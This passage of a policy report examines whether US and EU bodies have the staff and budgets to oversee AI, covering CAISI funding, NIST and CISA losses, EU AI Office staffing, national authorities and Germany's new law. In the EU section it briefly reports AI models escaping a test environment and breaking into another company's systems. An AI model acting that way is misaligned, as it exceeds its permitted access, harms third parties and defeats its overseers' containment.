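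In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first examined the timing of FDA decisions, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the approval rate among drugs still waiting. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, this rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen to a twelfth of the sixth-month rate. Before the deadlines existed, the rate did not peak in the sixth month.

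They then looked at what happened to 337 drugs the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious safety warning on a drug's label, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. These estimates adjust for the disease, the drug's novelty, the company's experience with the FDA and the year of submission. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggest that officials cut short the last stage of the review, when they settle the label and the plan for managing risks.

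Carpenter and colleagues think the agency's incentives push it to rush. A missed deadline is immediately obvious and may cost the agency money, while a bad approval may not be discovered for years, if ever. An AI licensing authority with a statutory deadline would face the same imbalance, perhaps in a worse form, because nobody has a well-established system for tracing harm back to a model.

The FDA has disputed the evidence for years. When Carpenter and two other colleagues published an earlier version in 2008, the agency pointed out mistakes in it. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings but replied that the FDA's own records had errors too. In his corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline had severe safety problems, against 5% of 226 others,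 compared with 14% and 3% originally. The corrected percentages amount to about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the comparison considerably.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli's *Time Enough for Safety* reanalysed the 2012 study with corrected data and more control variables, and found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli had responded to the 2008 study as an FDA economist, so he was not neutral, but that doesn't make the reanalysis wrong.

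Some independent support comes from abroad. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) pooled drug approvals from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, and found that 18.64% fell in December, more than twice the share expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also surged at the ends of months and before national holidays. The paper found more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths associated with drugs approved in these periods.

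No law required regulators to finish by Christmas. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators hurry to meet internal targets, and a larger staff might not change that. The American evidence does not isolate the effect of understaffing either, since the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. The drug studies test what happens when a regulator has to finish by a fixed date. Subject to the doubts just described, they suggest that it cuts corners. Too few staff would presumably make the rush worse, but neither study shows by how much.

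### Will, drafting or capacity

A sceptic could accept most of these findings and still blame bad drafting or a lack of political will.

Poor drafting clearly played a part in the federal failures. Lawrence and colleagues asked which agencies had to publish plans on regulating AI and got no answer. GAO later found that the White House science office had never told the agencies either. The definition of AI was so broad that agencies had to work out for themselves what to list. But clear instructions were not enough. The AI in Government Act contained four requirements with fixed dates, most addressed to a named agency, and the government met none of them on time. Two required the government's personnel office to plan and then create an official job category for AI work. By May 2024 the office still hadn't created one.

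GAO also provides the best evidence for the importance of will. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave new AI tasks to several central bodies, including the personnel office. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined 13 of the order's management and staffing requirements and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them by June 2024. This time the White House was paying attention. Embarrassment also seems to work, because at least eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation in the months after Lawrence and colleagues first released their findings. An agency that can comply within months of a critical report probably already had most of the capacity it needed.

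Agencies may also report their uses of AI out of self-interest. The Commerce Department's weather and ocean agency accounted for 36 of the department's 49 listed uses, and Lawrence and colleagues suggest that it may have been advertising its work to win funding.

But will and capacity are hard to separate, even in principle. In Huber and McCarty's model, a weak agency is unwilling to comply because it is weak. Legislators who don't much want a law enforced can also choose to underfund the agency that enforces it. Either could explain a finding that understaffed agencies enforce badly.

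One of the stronger studies that Lawrence and colleagues summarise is by Bolton, Potter and Thrower, who analysed 22,000 regulations that went through the White House's regulatory review office. They found that vacant leadership posts, too few staff and heavy workloads made it harder for presidents to push through their own priority rules. Presidents wanted these rules, so a lack of presidential interest can't explain the delays. The study only covers how rules are written, though, and a regulator that writes them slowly might still enforce them well.

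The Pentagon also shows that ambition and money don't guarantee skills. GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence* found that the office in charge of the department's responsible-AI rules still had workforce and collaboration problems after four years of work on them. Here too, weak capacity may not be the only cause, because the department's leaders put speed first in their January 2026 AI strategy.

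Current US policy makes capacity matter more because guidance from 2025 leaves each agency to design much of its own system for controlling high-impact AI. In *Who Governs Government AI*, Langevin (2026) expects the quality of these systems to depend on each agency's resources, regardless of what its mission requires. Her example is the small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., which uses AI in a sensitive field and was still working out its procedures.

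The EU may provide a better test. From December 2027, national authorities of very different sizes will have to enforce the same rules for high-risk AI, so differences in how the rules are written couldn't explain why some authorities do better. Researchers would still have to distinguish governments that can't staff their authorities from those that don't want to.

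## Staff and budgets in the United States

Federal agencies were already struggling to list their own AI tools before staff cuts began in 2025. Since then the government has taken more interest in testing frontier models, while several of the agencies that would do the testing have shrunk or lost their leaders. How serious this is depends on the agency and on whether one counts funding, positions or current staff.

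### What CAISI has to spend

The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, redirected it towards national security risks and foreign models. Most of its present tasks come from the AI Action Plan, which, as IFP points out, recommends work to agencies but doesn't legally require them to do it. CAISI has a fairly broad mandate but no legal powers over companies. Until Congress writes its duties into law, another secretary could redirect it as easily as Lutnick did.

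Published figures for the federal AI security center's budget run from $10 million to $100 million, mostly because they measure different things. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). IFP's figure of about $15 million adds part of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government IT. The loan covered 2025 and 2026, so about a third of the $15 million was borrowed money that won't be available in 2027. The loan was also meant largely to help federal agencies adopt AI safely, a narrower purpose than the Action Plan's.

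The administration wants to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026). IFP puts the request at $27 million. The extra money would pay for testing commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, studying the best Chinese models, and tracking AI progress generally.

The administration's request would more than double CAISI's size, but only to about what IFP considers the useful minimum. IFP estimates that on $26 million a year, CAISI could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, but could do little with industry or foreign partners and couldn't work incident response into industry standards. The request also predates the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5.

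IFP's higher estimate, $84 million, covers all of CAISI's tasks under the Action Plan that concern preparing for advanced AI. The largest item is $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards, and another $13.7 million would pay for monitoring new models and running the tests. IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million appropriation would pay for about 28 people, with nothing left for computing power or outside contractors.

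Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a House bill to put CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. His bill would authorise only $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. When the House science committee took up the bill in June 2026, he called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He conceded that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needs. The committee's chairman also wants a higher figure, and the White House science director has told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources.

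Even if the bill passes, it would only authorise the money. Congress would still have to appropriate it in a separate law, so a centre authorised to receive $20 million could go on receiving $10 million. The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove that cap too.

| Amount | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for 2026, a maximum | Last full-year appropriation |
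| About $15 million | IFP's figure for 2026, with part of the loan | Loan covered 2025 and 2026 only |
| $20 million a year | Authorisation in Obernolte's bill, 2027 to 2032 | Approved in committee, June 2026 |
| $26 million a year | IFP's estimate for a limited CAISI | Estimate |
| $28 million | Administration's request for 2027 | Awaiting Congress |
| $84 million a year | IFP's estimate for the Action Plan tasks | Estimate |
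| About $100 million a year | Obernolte's estimate | Amendment withdrawn |

Gates and Szakal give CAISI's funding but not its headcount, which is harder to establish. The software trade association SIIA said, in a statement published by Senator Young's office, that the UK's AISI has ten times CAISI's staff and funding. SIIA was arguing for a bill that would strengthen CAISI, and its round figure is probably a rough comparison. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News puts the British budget at about eight times CAISI's. At IFP's cost per employee, even $15 million would pay for only about 40 technical staff, so CAISI probably had fewer than that in 2026 unless other agencies lent it people.

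The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October without a full budget, so agencies have been running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally keeps spending near the previous year's level. It expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bills on 12 November. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but gives no figure for CAISI. The two chambers also disagree over other science agencies, as McKenzie (2026) reported in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, so the final amount could easily remain unsettled into 2027. Until it is settled, CAISI is probably working with about $10 million a year and no loan.

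### What NIST has lost

In CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026), Kevin Stine, who directs NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, said that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had shed more than 700 positions since President Trump took office in January 2025. His laboratory had lost about 89 people in a year, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left. The laboratory works on IT standards and testing, and IFP says that CAISI's remit now overlaps with much of its AI work.

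Many of these people resigned or accepted offers to leave. Managers have little say over which skills an agency loses this way, and engineers with good offers from industry are presumably among the first to go. Stine said the losses had forced his laboratory to narrow its priorities. The administration's priorities, which include AI, will come first, so AI testing may suffer less than the headline figure suggests, and other work more.

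The laboratory's encryption programme gives some idea of how the losses affect work that resembles auditing. Private laboratories test commercial products that use encryption, and NIST reviews the results before the US and Canadian governments rely on them. The reviewers, traditionally junior staff, read hundreds of pages of technical documents by hand. The last 30 reviews took an average of 348 days each, even though the reviewers had an existing standard to check products against, which AI testers mostly don't have.

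Yet the programme had also cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. David Hawes, who manages it, said that it had done so "in spite of the loss" of staff and would be much further ahead if they had stayed. Better methods made up for some of the missing staff. NIST hopes that automation will eventually bring reviews down to days, but it needs people to set up the automation.

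### Did Congress protect NIST?

The budget picture is arguably better than this, at least judging by NIST's total funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee said the 2026 law rejected the administration's plan to cut NIST's research and standards work by $150 million and gave the agency $1.847 billion in total. NIST received $1.157 billion in 2025.

But most of the increase did not reach NIST's scientists. According to Gates and Szakal's breakdown, about $663 million of the 2026 total was for projects that individual members of Congress had picked, often construction and research outside NIST. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programmes fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. Stine called these "relatively good numbers" compared with other proposals he had seen, which was fair, since Congress did spare the laboratories the deep cut.

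It may not do so again. For 2027 the administration has asked for $729.2 million for NIST's laboratories, which do its measurement science, within a Commerce Department request that is 12.4% below the 2026 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The House version gives the laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration wanted and 14% less than in 2026. It keeps $175 million for a NIST programme to help manufacturers that the administration wanted to abolish.

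NIST lost most of its 700 positions while its laboratory budget stayed almost flat. The administration can shrink an agency through hiring freezes and departure offers even when Congress refuses to cut its budget. If a campaign wins CAISI $84 million, CAISI would still need the administration to let it hire.

If Congress did nothing, IFP suggests that NIST's leaders could move funds from other laboratory work, much of which is flexible. Funding CAISI at $84 million would take about a tenth of what the laboratories received in 2026. IFP considers this a sensible use of discretion because the work overlaps, but the money would come from laboratories that had just lost staff.

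NIST's workload is growing. ARI (2026) and its allies noted in a letter to House appropriators that Congress had set aside $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work in 2026, including $10 million for CAISI. On the day the House science committee approved the CAISI bill, it also approved bills that would have NIST run a voluntary programme to track AI flaws, develop ways to document models, support research on where digital content comes from, write guidelines on federal data for AI training, and improve how it measures the energy and water that data centres use. Each task seems sensible for NIST, but combined with a 14% cut in laboratory funding, they are a good example of policy accumulation.

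### An understaffed cyber agency

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect federal networks and the companies that run critical infrastructure. If an AI model helped somebody attack a power company, CISA would be among the first agencies involved. The agency lost staff to cuts in 2025 and has spent much of 2026 trying to reverse them.

In September, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that about 250 prospective hires were awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). CISA wanted to use them to rebuild its core teams (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). They will probably help the agency in 2027, but a person awaiting clearance can't investigate an attack, so in September CISA had the posts and had chosen the people but had not gained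 the capacity.

New recruits don't immediately replace experienced staff either. Lindsey Cerkovnik, the head of CISA's vulnerability response, was preparing in October to leave after nearly six years at the agency, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (2026). She had helped oversee its work on tracking software flaws. That work is becoming more important as AI models get better at finding them.

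CISA had gone almost 22 months without a permanent director when President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, a security executive at the software company Palantir, to lead it in November (DiMolfetta, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*, 2026). An acting head is usually in a weaker position to fight for staff or make long-term plans. The agency was also finalising a rule on reporting cyber incidents, which will give its staff more reports to read.

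### The June order and CAISI's silence

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It gave much of the testing work to other agencies. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, set out its main provisions in a letter later that month. As Budd (2026) describes it, the work has three parts:

- The Treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA must develop a classified process for measuring how good advanced models are at cyber operations.
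- The same agencies decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
- The director of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers.

Budd's list does not include CAISI. He wrote because of press reports that the White House had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and he asked that it continue where possible. His argument was partly that CAISI's evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reported serious security weaknesses, so that American businesses could avoid them. CAISI published one such evaluation as late as May 2026.

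Budd didn't get what he asked for. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August, but in November CAISI was still not publishing, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about it. Not publishing weakens CAISI more than it would weaken an agency with enforcement powers. CAISI can't order a company to fix a model, but it can publish results that lead customers to avoid the model or other officials to act. When it doesn't publish, its influence depends on whoever reads its reports inside government.

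The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Other staff have left too. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre reports informally to a White House office, but the details are hard to check. Being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money, as some people think, but an informal arrangement is easy to change, and critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings that embarrass AI companies.

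The administration has also renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because it calls AI "super intelligence". Obernolte's bill would name the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

### Has the capacity moved to the security agencies?

Defenders of the June order could say that federal capacity to test AI has moved rather than disappeared. The NSA has strong cybersecurity expertise, as Budd agrees, and it can handle secret attack information that CAISI may never see. It is probably better than CAISI at judging whether a new model would help hackers break into a bank. IFP also expects CAISI to work with other agencies on some tests, such as those for chemical and biological weapons.

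The benchmarking process is good evidence against the claim that Washington can't evaluate models at all, but it does less for the oversight regimes that legislators are proposing. It covers cyber skills, so it would miss a model that gives dangerous biological advice or ignores its operators' instructions. It also tests only the model, while an audit covers the company behind it too. A regulator who orders a company to change something usually has to show the evidence, which is difficult if the evidence is classified. The process also wouldn't help state officials review a developer's safety framework.

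The security agencies' capacity is also hard to assess from outside, since the NSA's budget is secret. CISA, one of the three bodies in charge of the new process, is still rebuilding. The same few senior officials are taking on more jobs. In November, the White House picked intelligence chief Jay Clayton, who already had AI duties, to run its cyber office temporarily as well (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). A new "Super Intelligence Force" is meant to coordinate federal AI policy (Open Magazine, 2026, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*). Coordination helps only if some agency has enough testers and investigators. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor companies' promises under the White House Accord.

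*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, is more pessimistic. It argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the AI work the Action Plan gives the Commerce Department, including standards and the reliability of advanced systems. It proposes a national AI laboratory, which the department would sponsor and fund as a federal research centre. A memo proposing a new institution would be expected to find existing ones inadequate, but its description of CAISI's position fits the budget figures fairly well.

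### What the states can do

The states have assigned their frontier-model laws to offices that mainly do other work. In California, developers report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which spends most of its time on fires, floods and earthquakes, and the attorney general can sue for penalties. New York has placed its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. That may be the better arrangement, because the department's staff already examine large, reluctant companies. Illinois will also have to judge whether the auditors its law requires developers to hire are competent.

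Few companies build frontier models, so even a small team should be able to handle the documents. It is harder to find officials who can tell whether a risk assessment is careful or merely polished. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists doubts that most states have such officials. In *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons* (Siegel Singh, 2026), she argues that state agencies often have to carry out AI laws without enough expertise, staff or money.

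Siegel Singh's main example is a 2023 California law that required the state's Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system used by state agencies. The department gathered its information through two rounds of emails to agencies, then reported that they had no such systems. Siegel Singh found several possible examples in public sources, including a commercial algorithm that scores unemployment claims for likely fraud and software that processes documents to decide who is eligible for health insurance.

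Some of her examples are weaker than others. A chatbot for student aid applicants may well fall outside a law about systems that help to make discretionary decisions, and the finance department's tool was only planned. The fraud score is a much stronger example. A different department administers the frontier-model law, and its staff may do better. Still, California is home to most of the leading American AI companies, so one would expect it to find the technical staff to do this properly more easily than any other state.

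The federal cuts may have helped the states a little. Siegel Singh points out that layoffs in Washington and the private sector have put many skilled people on the job market, and she urges states to hire them. States that did so would gain people who already know how government works. But they would need money and the ability to hire quickly, and she acknowledges that state leaders find it hard to justify new posts when budgets are uncertain.

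Congress may also take much of the work away from state offices. Obernolte's wider draft bill with Representative Lori Trahan would override many state AI laws and write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call. If it passed while CAISI's budget was still $10 million a year, the state offices could lose their authority before the federal government had staff ready to take over.

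## Staff and national authorities in the European Union

Congress is still debating whether to put CAISI into law, but the European Union's AI Office already has statutory backing under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Office may not have enough people to do this well. The member states, which enforce most of the rules for AI systems, are further behind, and most missed the deadline for naming their enforcement authorities.

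### How many people work for the AI Office?

Reports from 2026 put the Office's staff, or its new recruits, at 36, 38, about 40, 71 and more than 140. These figures mostly describe different groups.

The largest figure covers the whole AI Office. Euronews (2025) reported that the Office had 100 full-time positions in May 2025 and planned to reach 140 by the end of the year. Virkkunen's reply to Parliament put the staff at more than 140, which suggests that the Office reached that number, though perhaps a little late. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page gives a figure of more than 125, but it is probably out of date, because Transformer reported the same number in autumn 2025.

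About half of these people work on things other than enforcing the AI Act. The Office also has units for robotics, health, innovation policy and "AI for Societal Good". Enforcement falls mainly to two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety. The safety unit looks at how developers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The two units had 71 people in total at the end of July, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

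Stan put the safety unit's staff at 36 in late July. Virkkunen had said over 40 before the August start date, and the New York Times, as summarised by Uuk, said about 40 in late September. A few departures and arrivals, or a count that left out temporary staff, could explain the difference. If Stan's figure is right, the compliance unit had about 35 people.

On 31 July the Associated Press reported that the Office was expanding with "an additional 38 people who will begin monitoring AI companies", in ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). These were probably vacancies rather than officials about to start work. In July the European Commission (2026) invited applications for about 40 contract posts that it expects to open in the Office's enforcement team during 2027. The posts depend on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034,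 and the Commission may adjust, postpone or stop the recruitment. So when the enforcement powers began, these posts were planned but their funding was not guaranteed.

The MLex article *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that the Office wanted 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test AI systems under official supervision. The 40 contract posts may be part of that plan or what remains of it.

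AI Founders compares the think tanks' request for 160 people by 2030 with the 36, so the request probably concerns the people who check models. It can't refer to the whole Office, which was aiming for 160 staff in 2025 and isn't far short of that already.

| Figure | Whom it counts | What kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| More than 140 | The whole AI Office, 2026 | Staff in post |
| 71 | Compliance and safety units, end of July 2026 | Staff in post |
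| 36 to just over 40 | Safety unit alone, 2026 | Staff in post |
| 38, or about 40 | Contract posts for enforcement during 2027 | Planned, subject to budget |
| 53 | Extra staff for central enforcement and a sandbox | Planned |
| 160 by 2030 | Probably staff who check models | Think tanks' request |

### Are 71 people enough?

According to Transformer, 27 AI companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models by September 2025. That would give the two units between two and three people per signatory, which seems reasonable, especially as only some signatories make frontier models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office also started fairly quickly, sending its first formal requests on 24 August.

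But the same people have a lot of other work. Transformer counted well over 100 responsibilities for the Office. It has since opened separate channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers at AI companies, and for businesses worried about the models they build on, and someone has to read the submissions. Its staff also write guidance and templates for those who must comply with the Act.

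Checking a developer's answer also takes far more work than requesting it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They point out that the most demanding obligations rely on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a developer used and how its models performed in tests. If they are right, the Office could get through its caseload with 71 people and still not know whether the answers were true.

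After more than 20 interviews, The New York Times concluded that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement of the Act. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. When the Office was new, he wrote that it had about 85 staff, about 30 of them working on the AI Act, and called for more than 200 to work on the rules. The number enforcing the Act has roughly doubled since then, but 40 new recruits would bring it to only about 110.

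More staff wouldn't close every gap. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, it was unclear whether the Commission could intervene, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

### Why posts stay empty

In 2025 the Office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. These salaries are good by most European standards, but technical staff at the top AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. Hiring also takes several months, and Uuk told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

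The Commission faces political pressure to keep a balance among 27 nationalities, and it normally hires only EU citizens, which rules out a large share of the world's AI researchers. But when it chose an American economist, Fiona Scott Morton, for a senior competition post in 2023, it said that EU rules allow institutions to employ non-EU staff under certain conditions. She withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from President Macron. So the Commission could probably hire a few non-EU specialists without a new law if governments accepted it.

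Senior posts took especially long to fill. More than 100 days after the Office started, CFG complained that the Office had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser's job closed in December 2024, but both posts were still empty in autumn 2025, so the Office recruited technical staff for more than a year without the two people best placed to judge them. Matthieu Delescluse now leads the safety unit, according to MLex's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, and the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate is chief scientific adviser.

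Some of this is still at an early stage. In July, the European Commission (2026) was looking for an administrative assistant whose tasks might include helping to organise recruitment for the Office's work on AI systems, which the omnibus had just expanded.

Outside experts can make up for part of the shortage. The Commission has appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who will advise the Office and national authorities for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also helps, and Anthropic has offered it access to Claude Mythos. Advisers like these can tell an official what to look for in a developer's test results, but they are less useful during the long middle of a case, when somebody has to read the files, write to the company's lawyers and draft a decision.

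### Naming an authority and staffing it

The AI Act gave every member state until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 member states, according to Marcelin.

A fuller record from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, listed nine states that had named both authorities as of 17 June 2026: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another twelve had drafted a law, made an announcement or named only one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither.

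Germany's law came into force at the end of July, bringing the count to at least ten member states. Poland's lower house had passed its law in June and sent it to the upper house, so the number in December is probably a little higher. It is unlikely that all 27 are ready, because many were still at the draft stage ten months after the deadline.

Countries did not finish in any obvious order of administrative strength. Malta and Cyprus finished before France, Sweden and the Netherlands. Large administrations have more existing bodies that could claim a share of the job, and a parliament may have to decide how to divide it. The Dutch draft, for example, divides the work among ten authorities. Much of the delay is probably political, then, and a poor guide to how well these countries will enforce the Act.

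Naming an authority is also easier than staffing it. Ireland designated 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities in a single statutory instrument, which a government can do without hiring anyone. Finland's list includes its Energy Authority and its Medicines Agency. Both presumably know their industries well, but neither would previously have needed many people who can examine a machine-learning system.

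Governments have been much quicker to name the bodies that protect fundamental rights, which can demand documents about high-risk systems. All 27 member states have done so. Austria has listed 19 such bodies but still has no market surveillance authority. Most of these bodies already existed, so listing them took very little work.

The count can also make a country look less prepared than it is. Spain set up a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act, but the country is among the twelve incomplete cases because its notifying authority exists only in a draft law.

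The Act requires national authorities to have adequate money, staff and technical resources, and to work independently and without bias. Hungary's market surveillance authority is its Minister for Enterprise Development. A minister may find it hard to look independent, particularly if the system under investigation belongs to another part of the government.

Where a country has no authority, people can be left without a remedy under rules that already apply. The bans on certain AI practices date from February 2025 and carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but last June no national body in Belgium or Greece was responsible for imposing them. *Keep AI Act National Implementation On Track*, a letter from campaigners published by epicenter.works, blames missing national laws for gaps in enforcement and legal certainty. Some countries have at least started work, and in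 November governments compared their experience of market surveillance and the bans at a meeting of the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. They hurried because the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August. In a draft resolution, members of the French Senate described the postponement of those duties as the main measure and noted that some other changes went beyond simplification.

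Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, got 16 extra months to comply, until 2 December 2027. Makers of regulated products that contain AI got until 2 August 2028. Certain organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights and send the results to their market surveillance authority. That duty also starts on 2 December 2027, so the authorities' workload will jump that day.

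Other duties kept their original dates or took effect sooner. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to disclose that they are machines, although providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to label AI-generated content. The law that gave national authorities more time also gave them a new ban to enforce from 2 December, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

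Legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and late national authorities. The New York Times reported that fear of losing ground to foreign competitors had also slowed the Act. Postponement is a remedy for the late standards, since the committees writing them mainly need time.

The delay is a weaker remedy for the authorities, because extra time helps them only if governments use it to hire. The original date put pressure on parliaments and finance ministries, and the omnibus has removed much of that pressure. But if the duties had started on schedule, a company in Denmark would have faced a supervisor while one in Belgium might not have, which would have been unfair to the Danish company without helping anyone in Belgium. The delay avoided that, but it also made the staff shortage less visible, since no one can yet point to a high-risk system that went unchecked.

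National budgets for 2027 should show whether governments are using the time to recruit. If national authorities take as long to hire as the Commission does, those that want trained staff by December 2027 will have to advertise in the first half of that year, and they can't advertise posts that have no funding.

One change in the omnibus could reduce the need for capacity. It puts the AI Office in charge of many chatbots and of AI inside the largest platforms, so the 27 member states no longer have to find their own specialists for those systems. But the Office took on this work in 2026 and hopes to add the staff for it in 2027.

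### The data protection precedent

The EU has already tried enforcing a demanding digital law through national authorities. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads any cross-border case and has to cooperate with the other national authorities. Many of the big American technology companies have their main European base in Ireland, so much of the hardest work went to the Irish Data Protection Commission, a fairly small regulator.

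The Irish data protection regulator's case against WhatsApp shows how long enforcement can take. The regulator opened its inquiry in December 2018 and announced a fine of €225 million in September 2021, after regulators in other member states had objected to the lower amount it proposed. Funding was only part of the problem. The regulator grew from about 30 people to about 200 in the decade to 2023, but its large cases still took years, partly because authorities working under different national procedures had to agree on the result.

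The EU responded in 2025 with a regulation on procedure in cross-border cases. It generally gives the lead authority 15 months to propose a decision, with up to 12 more for complicated cases. The regulation applies from April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR did.

Legislators avoided part of this problem in the AI Act by giving the Commission sole authority over general-purpose models, so no single country has to regulate OpenAI or Google on behalf of the others. But a slow AI Office would delay every such case, and no other authority could step in. National authorities still oversee most AI systems, and researchers whom Marcelin cites expect this to make enforcement uneven. The AI Board can advise these authorities and help them coordinate, but it has less power over them than the European Data Protection Board has over data protection regulators. That board was able to make the Irish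 regulator raise WhatsApp's fine.

Fixed time limits might speed up AI cases as well. In the studies of drug approval, though, officials seem to have hurried the last stage of a review as the deadline approached. An authority with three or four specialists could also meet its deadlines by opening only simple cases.

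## Germany's AI supervisor

Germany missed the EU's August 2025 deadline for naming its AI authorities by almost a year. In September 2025 the federal digital ministry, BMDS (2025), was still circulating a draft law with the section on budget costs left blank. An early election in February 2025 and the creation of the ministry that May probably explain part of the delay. The cabinet approved a bill on 11 February 2026 and the Bundestag passed it on 11 June. The law is dated 22 July and took effect a week later, four days before the Commission's own enforcement powers began. Its main part is the Bundesgesetzblatt's *KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz* (2026), or KI-MIG, which names the German authorities and sets out how they cooperate.

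Lack of time also shaped the result. The federal government (Bundesregierung) had considered a single authority for all AI systems, possibly under a treaty with the 16 states. It rejected the idea mainly because such a process would have run past the EU's deadline, according to the explanatory part of its bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The bill reached the Bundestag seven months after that deadline.

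### Who supervises what

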